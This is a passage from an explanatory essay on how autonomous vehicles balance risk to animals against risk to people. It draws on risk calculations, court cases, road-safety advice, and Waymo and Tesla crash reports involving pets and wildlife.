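Part of the proposal now exists, though developers rarely train cars on people's ethical ratings. Censi and colleagues' rulebook can learn details from local driving, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, but the rules that protect people rank above anything learned. Bad data could then make the car drive oddly without weakening those rules. *Commit2Drive* applies rules during training. If a rule forbids what the expert driver did, the developers correct the example before the model learns from it. Waymo uses a separate layer to check each path while the car is driving.

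Correcting training examples only makes bad behaviour less likely, because the model may still misjudge a scene unlike those in its training data. A check made while the car is driving can block a bad path whatever the model has learned, provided the car has recognised what is in front of it. The German commission's Rule 18 would allow either method as long as learning did not undermine the other rules.

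In the dog example, a learned driver might propose hard braking because people usually brake for dogs. A check with a 0.15% risk cap would allow this and reject the swerve. Within the cap, the car would still act on an exchange rate that nobody chose, but a bad rate could cause at most 15 injuries to people in 10,000 encounters.

The check wouldn't protect the dog, though. If the learned system had never been trained to respond to animals, it would plan to drive on, and a check that covers only danger to people would allow it. The check only stops the car from putting people in too much danger to save an animal. A regulator who also wanted to protect animals would need another rule, for example that the car must brake for any animal it detects if braking adds less than a stated amount of risk. That rule would be much closer than a ranking to what most drivers mean by looking out for animals.

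### Explaining a crash and meeting the unforeseen

After a crash, investigators could use a rulebook to find which rule decided the car's path, or a cost function to find how much each danger contributed, provided that the recorded estimates are right. A learned driving system provides no such record. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, and that this might be discovered only through long-term crash statistics. Neglect of animals could stay hidden even longer, because few people report the deaths of small animals such as hedgehogs.

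Learned systems have an advantage in situations that nobody anticipated. Suppose a car meets a frightened horse with a rider. A designer who wrote separate rules for people and animals may not have considered the two together, and software that labels the pair "animal" could ignore the rider. A planner such as Geisslinger and colleagues' would need someone to have specified that there is an unprotected person on the horse. A learned driver may slow down and keep its distance because the scene resembles a cyclist or something else in its recordings, but no one can be sure of that without testing it. Goodall's fallback of braking and evading is cruder but more predictable, though it could still be wrong here because a sudden manoeuvre might frighten the horse further.

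### When the dog might be a child

All these designs depend on the car identifying objects correctly. In the earlier example of a low shape at the kerb at dusk, the software rates the shape as 70% likely to be a dog, 25% a small child and 5% rubbish. If the shape moves into the road and the software acts only on the most likely class, it treats the shape as a dog. Under strict priority, the car then brakes gently and has nearly a 24% chance of hitting a child.

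If the software takes the 25% into account, even strict priority gives a different answer. Assume that hitting a child counts as one injury and is as likely, with each manoeuvre, as killing the dog was. The chance of injuring a person is then:

- Gentle braking: 0.01% + 25% × 95% ≈ 23.8%
- Hard braking: 0.1% + 25% × 30% = 7.6%
- Swerving: 5% + 25% × 5% ≈ 6.3%

Gentle braking was the safest choice for people when the shape was certainly a dog, but it is now by far the most dangerous. Hard braking lowers the chance of hitting whatever is in the road by 65 percentage points and adds 0.09 points of risk to other people, so it is safer for people overall than gentle braking whenever the chance that the shape is a child is above about 0.14%. Between that level and about 20%, a rule that puts people first requires hard braking. Above 20%, as with this shape, it requires the swerve.

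This gives dogs some protection that strict priority denies them, but only because an object classified as a dog might be a child. A cow or a pigeon gains little from it, and the protection shrinks as recognition improves. It also depends on a design that uses the class probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner allows for uncertainty about where road users will go, but not about what they are. In a hybrid, the rule check may fail at the same time as the learned driver, because a rule that protects children has no effect if the object list contains only a dog.

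An overconfident recognition system is dangerous even when the planner works correctly. Suppose the system estimates a 0.1% chance that a certain kind of shape is a child, when 1% of such shapes are children. At 0.1%, a car following strict priority still brakes gently. In 10,000 encounters, 100 of the shapes would be children. The car would hit 95 of them braking gently and 30 braking hard, so gentle braking would hit 65 more children to spare nine other people an injury.

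## Animals on real roads: drivers, courts and robotaxis

In 2008 the US Federal Highway Administration reported to Congress that vehicles on American roads hit between one and two million large animals a year, mostly deer, and that these collisions kill about 200 people and injure 26,000. The estimate is several times Goodall's count of 256,000 wildlife crashes for 2000, because many drivers never report hitting an animal. It implies that between one in 40 and one in 80 collisions injures somebody, and between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 kills somebody. German insurers receive well over 200,000 claims a year for collisions with deer, boar and other game, which usually kill fewer than 20 people a year.

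There are no comparable official figures for cats, squirrels or hedgehogs, because hitting one rarely damages the car or hurts anyone inside.

### Cats, deer and moose

Geisslinger and colleagues' formula for the change of speed in a collision shows how much an animal's weight matters. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 80 km/h loses about 0.2 km/h when it hits a 4 kg cat, 3.6 km/h with a 70 kg deer and 17 km/h with a 400 kg moose. Even a loss of 17 km/h is moderate for people wearing seat belts. But as with a cow, the formula understates the danger, because the bonnet knocks the moose's long legs away and its body comes through the windscreen or crushes the roof.

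A deer is lower and lighter, so the impact seldom kills anyone in a car. Allan Williams and JoAnn Wells of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, studied 147 fatal crashes with animals in nine states in the early 2000s. About three quarters involved deer. In most of the crashes, people died because the car then left the road and hit something else or the motorcyclist fell off. Many of the dead had not been wearing a seat belt or a helmet.

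A robotaxi crash in Burlingame, California, in May 2026 was less serious. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026), a deer ran in front of a Waymo car at about 1 a.m., and the car hit it at a recorded speed of 48 mph (77 km/h). The car had to be towed. The passenger was not wearing a seat belt, but Waymo reported no injury.

Hitting even a dog can be fatal for a motorcyclist, because a small knock to the front wheel may bring the motorcycle down. An animal that poses almost no danger to the people in a car may therefore endanger a motorcyclist riding beside or behind the car.

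It is much harder to count the people hurt by swerving. Crash statistics often record a driver who misses a deer and hits a tree only as having hit a tree. The crashes that Williams and Wells studied don't fill this gap, because in those the vehicle hit the animal. A fair comparison would also need to include drivers who swerved without harm, and they have no reason to report it. The usual advice against swerving therefore depends more on physics and crash investigation than on a measured comparison of the risks.

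### Why drivers learn to brake and stay in lane

In most countries, insurers, police forces and motoring clubs generally advise drivers who see an animal to slow down early, brake firmly if it enters the road, keep the wheel straight and accept a collision if there is no room to stop.

One reason is that a driver who swerves round the deer may hit an oncoming car. If the cars are similar and both travelling at 80 km/h, the formula gives a speed change of about 80 km/h for each, more than 20 times the change from hitting the deer. Hitting a tree or going into a ditch can be nearly as bad. A frightened driver also tends to turn the wheel too far and then overcorrect, and has no time to check whether the next lane is empty.

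Moose are the main exception. Drivers in Sweden and parts of Canada learn to brake hard and, if they can't stop in time, to steer behind the animal, because it will probably keep moving forward and a glancing blow is better than a direct one. The Swedish car magazine *Teknikens Värld* tests new cars with a sudden double lane change, known as the moose test. In 1997 a Mercedes A-Class rolled over in the test, and Mercedes responded by fitting electronic stability control to every A-Class. Stability control makes a skid less likely when a driver swerves, but the driver still needs clear space to steer into.

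The advice to brake also has exceptions, mainly when another vehicle is close behind. It doesn't include a figure for how close is too close, and drivers learn to judge that from experience.

Waymo describes a similar policy. David Margines, its director of product management, told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that the company's cars avoid large animals because it gives priority to "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, he said, the software takes into account that braking or evading "can be dangerous in and of itself". He mentioned no number or limit. Berk raised the harder question of porcupines, foxes and animals that might be pets, but Margines's published answer covers only large animals and very small ones.

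The standard advice was also written for human drivers. A robotaxi can track the next lane and the car behind at the same time as the dog, and it doesn't panic. Moving into a lane that its sensors show is empty may be sensible. But its tyres have no more grip than those of other cars, and it can't control the driver behind.

### Ducklings on a Quebec highway

In June 2010, Emma Czornobaj, then in her early twenties, saw a group of ducklings beside Highway 30 in Candiac, south of Montreal. She stopped her car in the left lane and got out to help them. André Roy, riding a motorcycle with his 16-year-old daughter Jessie behind him, ran into the stationary car, and both died.

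In 2014 a jury convicted Czornobaj of two counts of criminal negligence causing death and two of dangerous driving causing death. The judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail, which she could serve at weekends, with community service and a ten-year driving ban. The Quebec Court of Appeal upheld her convictions in 2017.

The jury had to decide how far the driver's conduct departed from what a reasonable person would do in the same circumstances. It didn't have to decide whether people come before ducklings, although people often retell the case as a warning never to stop for animals. Under Canadian law, dangerous driving requires a marked departure, and criminal negligence requires one that is both marked and substantial. The driver had left her car standing in the overtaking lane of a fast road to help ducklings that were at the roadside and not about to go under her wheels. Stopping to help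 them on a quiet country lane would probably have harmed nobody.

Hardly anyone disputed that Czornobaj meant no harm, but her good intentions could not excuse the risk, because the legal test is what a reasonable driver would have foreseen. Applying that test is close to what a self-driving car's planner does when it estimates the danger of each manoeuvre, except that the jury had no probabilities and relied on a description of the road and its members' sense of how people drive.

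The case is a poor guide to ordinary braking. A car that slows for two seconds poses a brief and familiar problem for the driver behind, but a car standing in a fast lane endangers everyone who comes along until it moves. A self-driving car that hit a cat and then stopped in its lane to await instructions would also endanger approaching traffic, even if it had reacted faultlessly to the cat.

### Hares, foxes and pigeons in German courts

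German courts have often had to decide whether a driver should have braked or swerved for a small animal. These cases are usually about money, such as whether an insurer must pay for a wrecked car or how two drivers should split the cost of a rear-end crash.

In 1996 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a driver who swerved to avoid a hare had been grossly negligent, and the insurer did not have to pay. Partial insurance covers collisions with game, and the law can also entitle a driver to the cost of a reasonable attempt to prevent one. But a hare does little damage to a car, so a dangerous swerve is out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

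In 2007 the same court was more lenient towards a customer who had damaged a hire car while avoiding a fox. His contract made him liable only if he had been grossly negligent. The court held that swerving for a fox is not necessarily gross negligence, even when it is a mistake, because a driver may react by reflex to an animal that suddenly appears. The two rulings concerned different contracts and different facts, so they don't establish that foxes rank above hares. Courts have considered the animal's size along with the speed and the time available.

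A second group of cases is about braking. Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason and requires the driver behind to keep enough distance to stop. A small animal on a fast road is often not a compelling reason. In town, the driver behind usually bears more of the liability. In 2014 the local court in Munich held a driver mostly responsible for running into a car that had braked for a squirrel. In 2018 the court in Dortmund ruled in favour of a driver who had braked for a pigeon at low speed.

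German judges can divide the damages, for instance by making the driver who braked bear a quarter of them. This lets them treat fault as a matter of degree, which a strict ranking of humans above animals can't do. A driver who brakes hard for a squirrel while being tailgated may be partly wrong, and more wrong at 100 km/h than at 30.

These rulings agree only partly with the German ethics commission, which puts protecting highly developed animals above avoiding simple property damage, but only if nobody can get hurt. A court that refuses to make an insurer pay for damage caused by avoiding a hare seems to put the car above the animal, although a sharp swerve at speed also endangers the driver. Unlike the commission's ranking, the judges' approach can protect an animal even when there is a slight danger to people, as in the pigeon case.

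Judges have the advantage over programmers of knowing what happened, but they see a biased selection of cases. If a driver brakes for a squirrel and nobody runs into her, there is nothing to bring to court. Rulings therefore cover many stops that went wrong and almost none of the far more numerous harmless ones, so software trained on them would be too reluctant to brake.

### The careful and competent driver

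Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

The phrase comes from the law on human driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates and juries decide what such a driver would have done, using their own knowledge of the roads, the Highway Code and earlier decisions rather than a list of manoeuvres. The standard is therefore an example of experience-based ethics, although Parliament fixed the words in advance. It is also more demanding than copying average drivers, many of whom follow too closely and look at their phones.

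Two old English cases show how negligence law might apply to drivers who brake for animals. In *Parkinson v Liverpool Corporation* (1950), a bus driver braked suddenly for a dog, and a standing passenger fell and was hurt. The Court of Appeal held that the driver had not been negligent, because he had acted as a reasonable driver would in an emergency. In *Gussman v Gratton-Storey* (1968), the court found that a driver who braked hard for a pheasant had been negligent towards the traffic behind.

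Under strict priority, both drivers would have been wrong, because each put people in more danger for an animal's sake. Yet an English court did not hold the bus driver liable, even though a person was injured. It accepted some risk to passengers as part of reasonable driving. The decision doesn't mean that a dog's life was worth the injury, since the driver had no time to compare them and running over a dog may also endanger the people on board.

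Applying the standard to software raises difficulties that neither court faced. The bus driver's excuse was that he had only a moment to react, but software designers have years to decide how a car should respond. A careful and competent driver also has only human eyesight and reaction times, so a car could meet the standard and still hit a dog that it could have stopped for, as long as no person could have. The Act allows for this by making human driving the minimum, but doesn't settle how much better a car should be or whether animals count towards "safety".

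The standard was not yet in full operation in October 2026. The government had announced in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. *Koppla husdjuren*, an article on robotaxis and pets from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Uber and the British developer Wayve started a cautious taxi service in London in the summer of 2026. The detailed principles will matter a great deal for animals, because if they refer only to injuries to people, a manufacturer could satisfy them with a planner that gives no weight to a dog's safety.

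### When a Waymo slows down for an animal

Since 2021, the United States has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The companies write these reports themselves, and the reports don't establish who was at fault.

One crash that Waymo reported closely resembles the example of a dog in the road and a car behind. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025), a dog stepped off the kerb in Phoenix in December 2025, and a Waymo began slowing and moving into the lane on its right. The car behind ran into the Waymo. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries, and Waymo reported no harm to the dog.

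Three other crashes followed a similar pattern:

- In Paradise Valley, Arizona, in May 2025, a Waymo braked for a cat but still touched it, and the cat ran off. An SUV then hit the stopped Waymo, and another car ran into the SUV and a third vehicle. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025) records an airbag deployment but no injuries.
- In Los Angeles the same month, a Waymo began braking for a dog and its test driver took over and kept braking. The driver behind swerved, clipped the Waymo and then hit the dog, which left the scene, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10837* (2025).
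- In San Francisco in November 2025, a Waymo slowed for a flock of birds flying low across the road, and an SUV drove into the back of it. The account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-12061* (2025) mentions no injuries, but the Waymo needed a tow.

These crashes are evidence against the claim that robotaxis respond only to animals big enough to damage them. The No Kill Advocacy Center, an American group, makes this claim in *Waymo hits a dog* while campaigning for a law that would require autonomous cars to brake for cats and other small animals. The group relies on a 2022 paper by Singer and Tse. By its account, they found that carmakers had chosen not to protect small animals, and that only animals as big as moose got any protection, and only because hitting one could wreck the car or hurt its occupants. That may have been true of the systems Singer and Tse reviewed, but by 2025 Waymo's cars were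 slowing for cats, dogs and birds.

It is less clear why they slowed. Strict priority would forbid slowing for birds if this made a rear-end crash even slightly more likely and brought no benefit to people. The San Francisco car may therefore have given the birds some weight. But it may have misidentified them, estimated that slowing was safest for its passengers, or failed to allow enough for the SUV. Each explanation fits Waymo's account equally well. The crash also illustrates Margines's warning about braking for small animals, although he had given birds as an example where the software recognises this danger.

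A search of federal data for "animal" crashes could easily miss all four, because each filing classifies the crash by the vehicle that hit the Waymo, an SUV or a passenger car. A count of animal collisions therefore leaves out some of the cases in which a car spared an animal and a person was harmed as a result. Those cases matter most for deciding how much weight to give harm to animals relative to harm to people.

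### When slowing down isn't enough

Waymo's cars have also hit animals despite attempts to avoid them. In May 2023 one killed a small dog in San Francisco. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*, reported the company's initial finding that the system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact". In August 2024 another small dog ran out from between parked cars in the same city. The Waymo braked heavily, but a front tyre hit the dog as the car was stopping, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024).

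The filings for 2026 include three more cases in which a Waymo slowed for an animal but still collided with it. On a Texas freeway in January, a Waymo with a test driver hit a raccoon at a recorded 49 mph (79 km/h), according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026). In Los Angeles in May, a domestic animal ran into an intersection and a Waymo hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h), according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026). In San Francisco in June, a dog trailing a leash came out from between two parked cars. The Waymo slowed and steered left, but the dog ran into its right side, and by the time the car stopped, the leash was stuck under a front tyre, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026). The animals in Los Angeles and San Francisco were injured.

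In these cases the cars probably could not physically have stopped in time. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres every second, so it cannot stop for a dog that appears from behind a parked car a few metres ahead. Driving more slowly past parked cars would help protect both dogs and children, but it would make every passenger's trip somewhat longer. The company therefore chooses between a dog's life and a passenger's time before the emergency, when it decides how fast its cars should pass parked cars at night.

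Several other filings don't mention any attempt to brake or steer. In January 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a domestic animal that came out from a gap in stopped traffic (NHTSA, *Report 30270-9822*, 2025). In September 2025, Waymos in Austin hit two domestic animals on narrow streets lined with parked cars. One appeared to be a cat (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11840*, 2025), and the other came out from in front of a parked vehicle at 2:45 a.m. (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11698*, 2025). The cars may still have responded, since the company decides what to include in a short narrative, and a car may have begun braking too late for it to matter.

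### KitKat

The best-known victim is KitKat, a tabby cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Late one evening in October 2025, a Waymo stopped outside to pick up passengers, and KitKat died after the car ran over him. In its first public statement, quoted in The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*, Waymo said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

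According to the company's federal filing (NHTSA, *Report 30270-12070*, 2025), the cat came over while the passengers were boarding and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched by the front of the car and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further underneath. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, and the car drove off, hitting the cat with a rear tyre. The New York Times published surveillance footage of the scene that December.

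Nobody had to choose between a person and an animal here. The car was at the kerb, and waiting would have delayed its passengers by a few seconds. If the planner had no record of KitKat under the car, it could have killed him whether it used an exchange rate between animals and people or gave people strict priority, and giving cats more weight would not have helped. The software either failed to detect the cat, lost track of him once he was out of sight, or did not treat an animal under a stationary car as an obstacle.

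A human driver might not have seen KitKat either. But most people would notice somebody crouching beside a front wheel and wonder why, or the pedestrian could have knocked on the window. Experienced drivers pick up such clues without a rule about cats, and a rule covering all the clues would be hard to write. A narrower rule would have worked here, such as requiring a car's sensors to confirm that the space underneath is clear before it pulls away.

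A month later, on 30 November, a Waymo carrying a family hit a small unleashed dog in the city's Western Addition. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reported that the dog was so badly injured that it had to be put down. Dagens PS adds that the owners reportedly could not afford treatment estimated at more than 300,000 kronor. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), gives a speed of 20 mph (32 km/h) and the point of contact, but not whether the car braked.

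One of the passengers wrote on Reddit that a human driver might not have avoided the dog either, but would have reacted differently to a bump and "a car full of screaming people". This is a fair criticism about what happens after the collision. British law requires a driver who hits a dog to stop, and a decent driver would also look for the owner or a vet. The passenger said Waymo called to check on the family and sent staff to look for the owner. None of the approaches to weighing risks covers the duty to stop and help, although doing so usually endangers nobody if the car can pull over first.

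### Musk and the "pet destroyers"

After KitKat's death, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla runs a rival robotaxi service, wrote that "many pets will be saved by autonomy". In October 2026 he used the subject to criticize Waymo. Tesla had just extended its Austin robotaxi hours from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Musk was asked why the service could not run later. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

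Musk went further in a livestreamed interview with a Tesla owners' club, calling Waymo's cars "pet destroyers". *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reported the remark on 12 October, along with his promise of an update to help Tesla's cars detect animals at night. A Daily Mail story that appeared a week later in Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis 'pet destroyers'* (2026) pointed out that Musk had given no date for the update and no data on how well it worked.

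The same story compared the companies' federal filings. From July 2025 to July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine collisions with animals, six of which it called domestic. Tesla reported one, involving a car with a human supervisor. Ghanamma rightly warns that a direct comparison is difficult, because Tesla had far fewer cars and most of its unsupervised ones were in Austin.

The hours of service may matter as much as the size of the fleet. Filings give the time of day for eight of Waymo's collisions with animals that year, including those with KitKat, the raccoon and the deer. Six of the eight happened between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., when Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were off the road. That supports Musk's view that night driving is dangerous for animals. It also means Tesla's better record may reflect when its cars drove rather than how well they detected pets.

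Waymo's cars use lidar to detect obstacles in the dark, whereas Tesla's rely on cameras. Dagens PS notes that lidar is generally better at this, though Musk has dismissed it as hopeless. Waymo says its cars hit animals because they appear suddenly and from difficult angles. This fits the filings about parked cars, since no sensor on the car can detect a dog hidden behind a van.

Keeping robotaxis off the road at night can protect animals without requiring any trade-off during an emergency. But the company loses fares, and some customers left without a ride home will drive themselves when they are tired or drunk, which puts people at risk. A company that closed its service at 11 p.m. only to protect pets would be making the same kind of trade as one that programmed its cars to brake for dogs, and would find it just as hard to show that the trade was worth it.

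### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The San Francisco Chronicle, as cited by The Independent, found at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo cars in federal data from mid-2021 to late 2025. Five of them killed the animal. The count probably excludes the Western Addition dog, because the filing on that collision came in December. That dog, the raccoon, the deer and the two animals hit in Los Angeles and San Francisco in May and June 2026 bring the total to about 19.

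That number is hard to judge without a comparison, and figures for human drivers are poor. The Independent quotes an estimate from an Indiana University article that drivers hit 5.4 million cats a year, presumably in the United States. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so this would be about one cat every 560,000 miles. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the human rate, they would have hit nearly 500 cats.

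Waymo's cars would be far safer for animals than human drivers if both figures were sound, but the estimate for cats is rough, and a car may run over a small animal without anyone noticing. Waymo learned only later that KitKat had died. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, argues that his death might never have become public without the bystanders. It found that Waymo had told California's motor vehicle department about a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner but not about KitKat or the Western Addition dog. The state said that no report was required, and KitKat and the dog are both in the federal database. In June 2025, NHTSA also replaced its requirement to report any physical contact with reporting thresholds, so the totals before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

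IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the best independent research on robotaxi safety, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and few people report hitting a squirrel, so it doesn't show whether robotaxis hit fewer small animals. A car that crashes less often does, however, probably face fewer emergencies in which it has to choose between a person and an animal. The results varied by city, and Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

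### Inferring a car's priorities from its crashes

A researcher can't work out how much weight Waymo's software gives a dog without knowing how often its cars brake for dogs without an accident. The four crashes that followed braking or slowing for an animal led to one reported injury. If the cars braked or slowed for animals 1,000 times in all, the risk of injuring someone was 0.1% each time, the same as for hard braking in the example of the dog and the cyclist, but if they did so 100,000 times, it was 0.001%. Only Waymo can know which figure is closer, because crash reports don't include stops that didn't lead to a crash.

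Even the true rate would only show how dangerous the stops turned out to be, whereas a planner acts on the risk it predicts. The Phoenix car may have wrongly predicted that the driver behind had plenty of room, in which case the prediction needs correcting. Or it may have predicted a small chance of a collision and braked anyway to avoid the dog. In that case, it was applying a trade-off between risk to people and harm to animals that no regulator or member of the public has seen.

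Waymo could distinguish the two by publishing the planner's log from that crash, including the paths it rejected and the danger it predicted for each. The filing includes neither of these, nor the distance to the car behind, which a German or English court would probably have asked about first.
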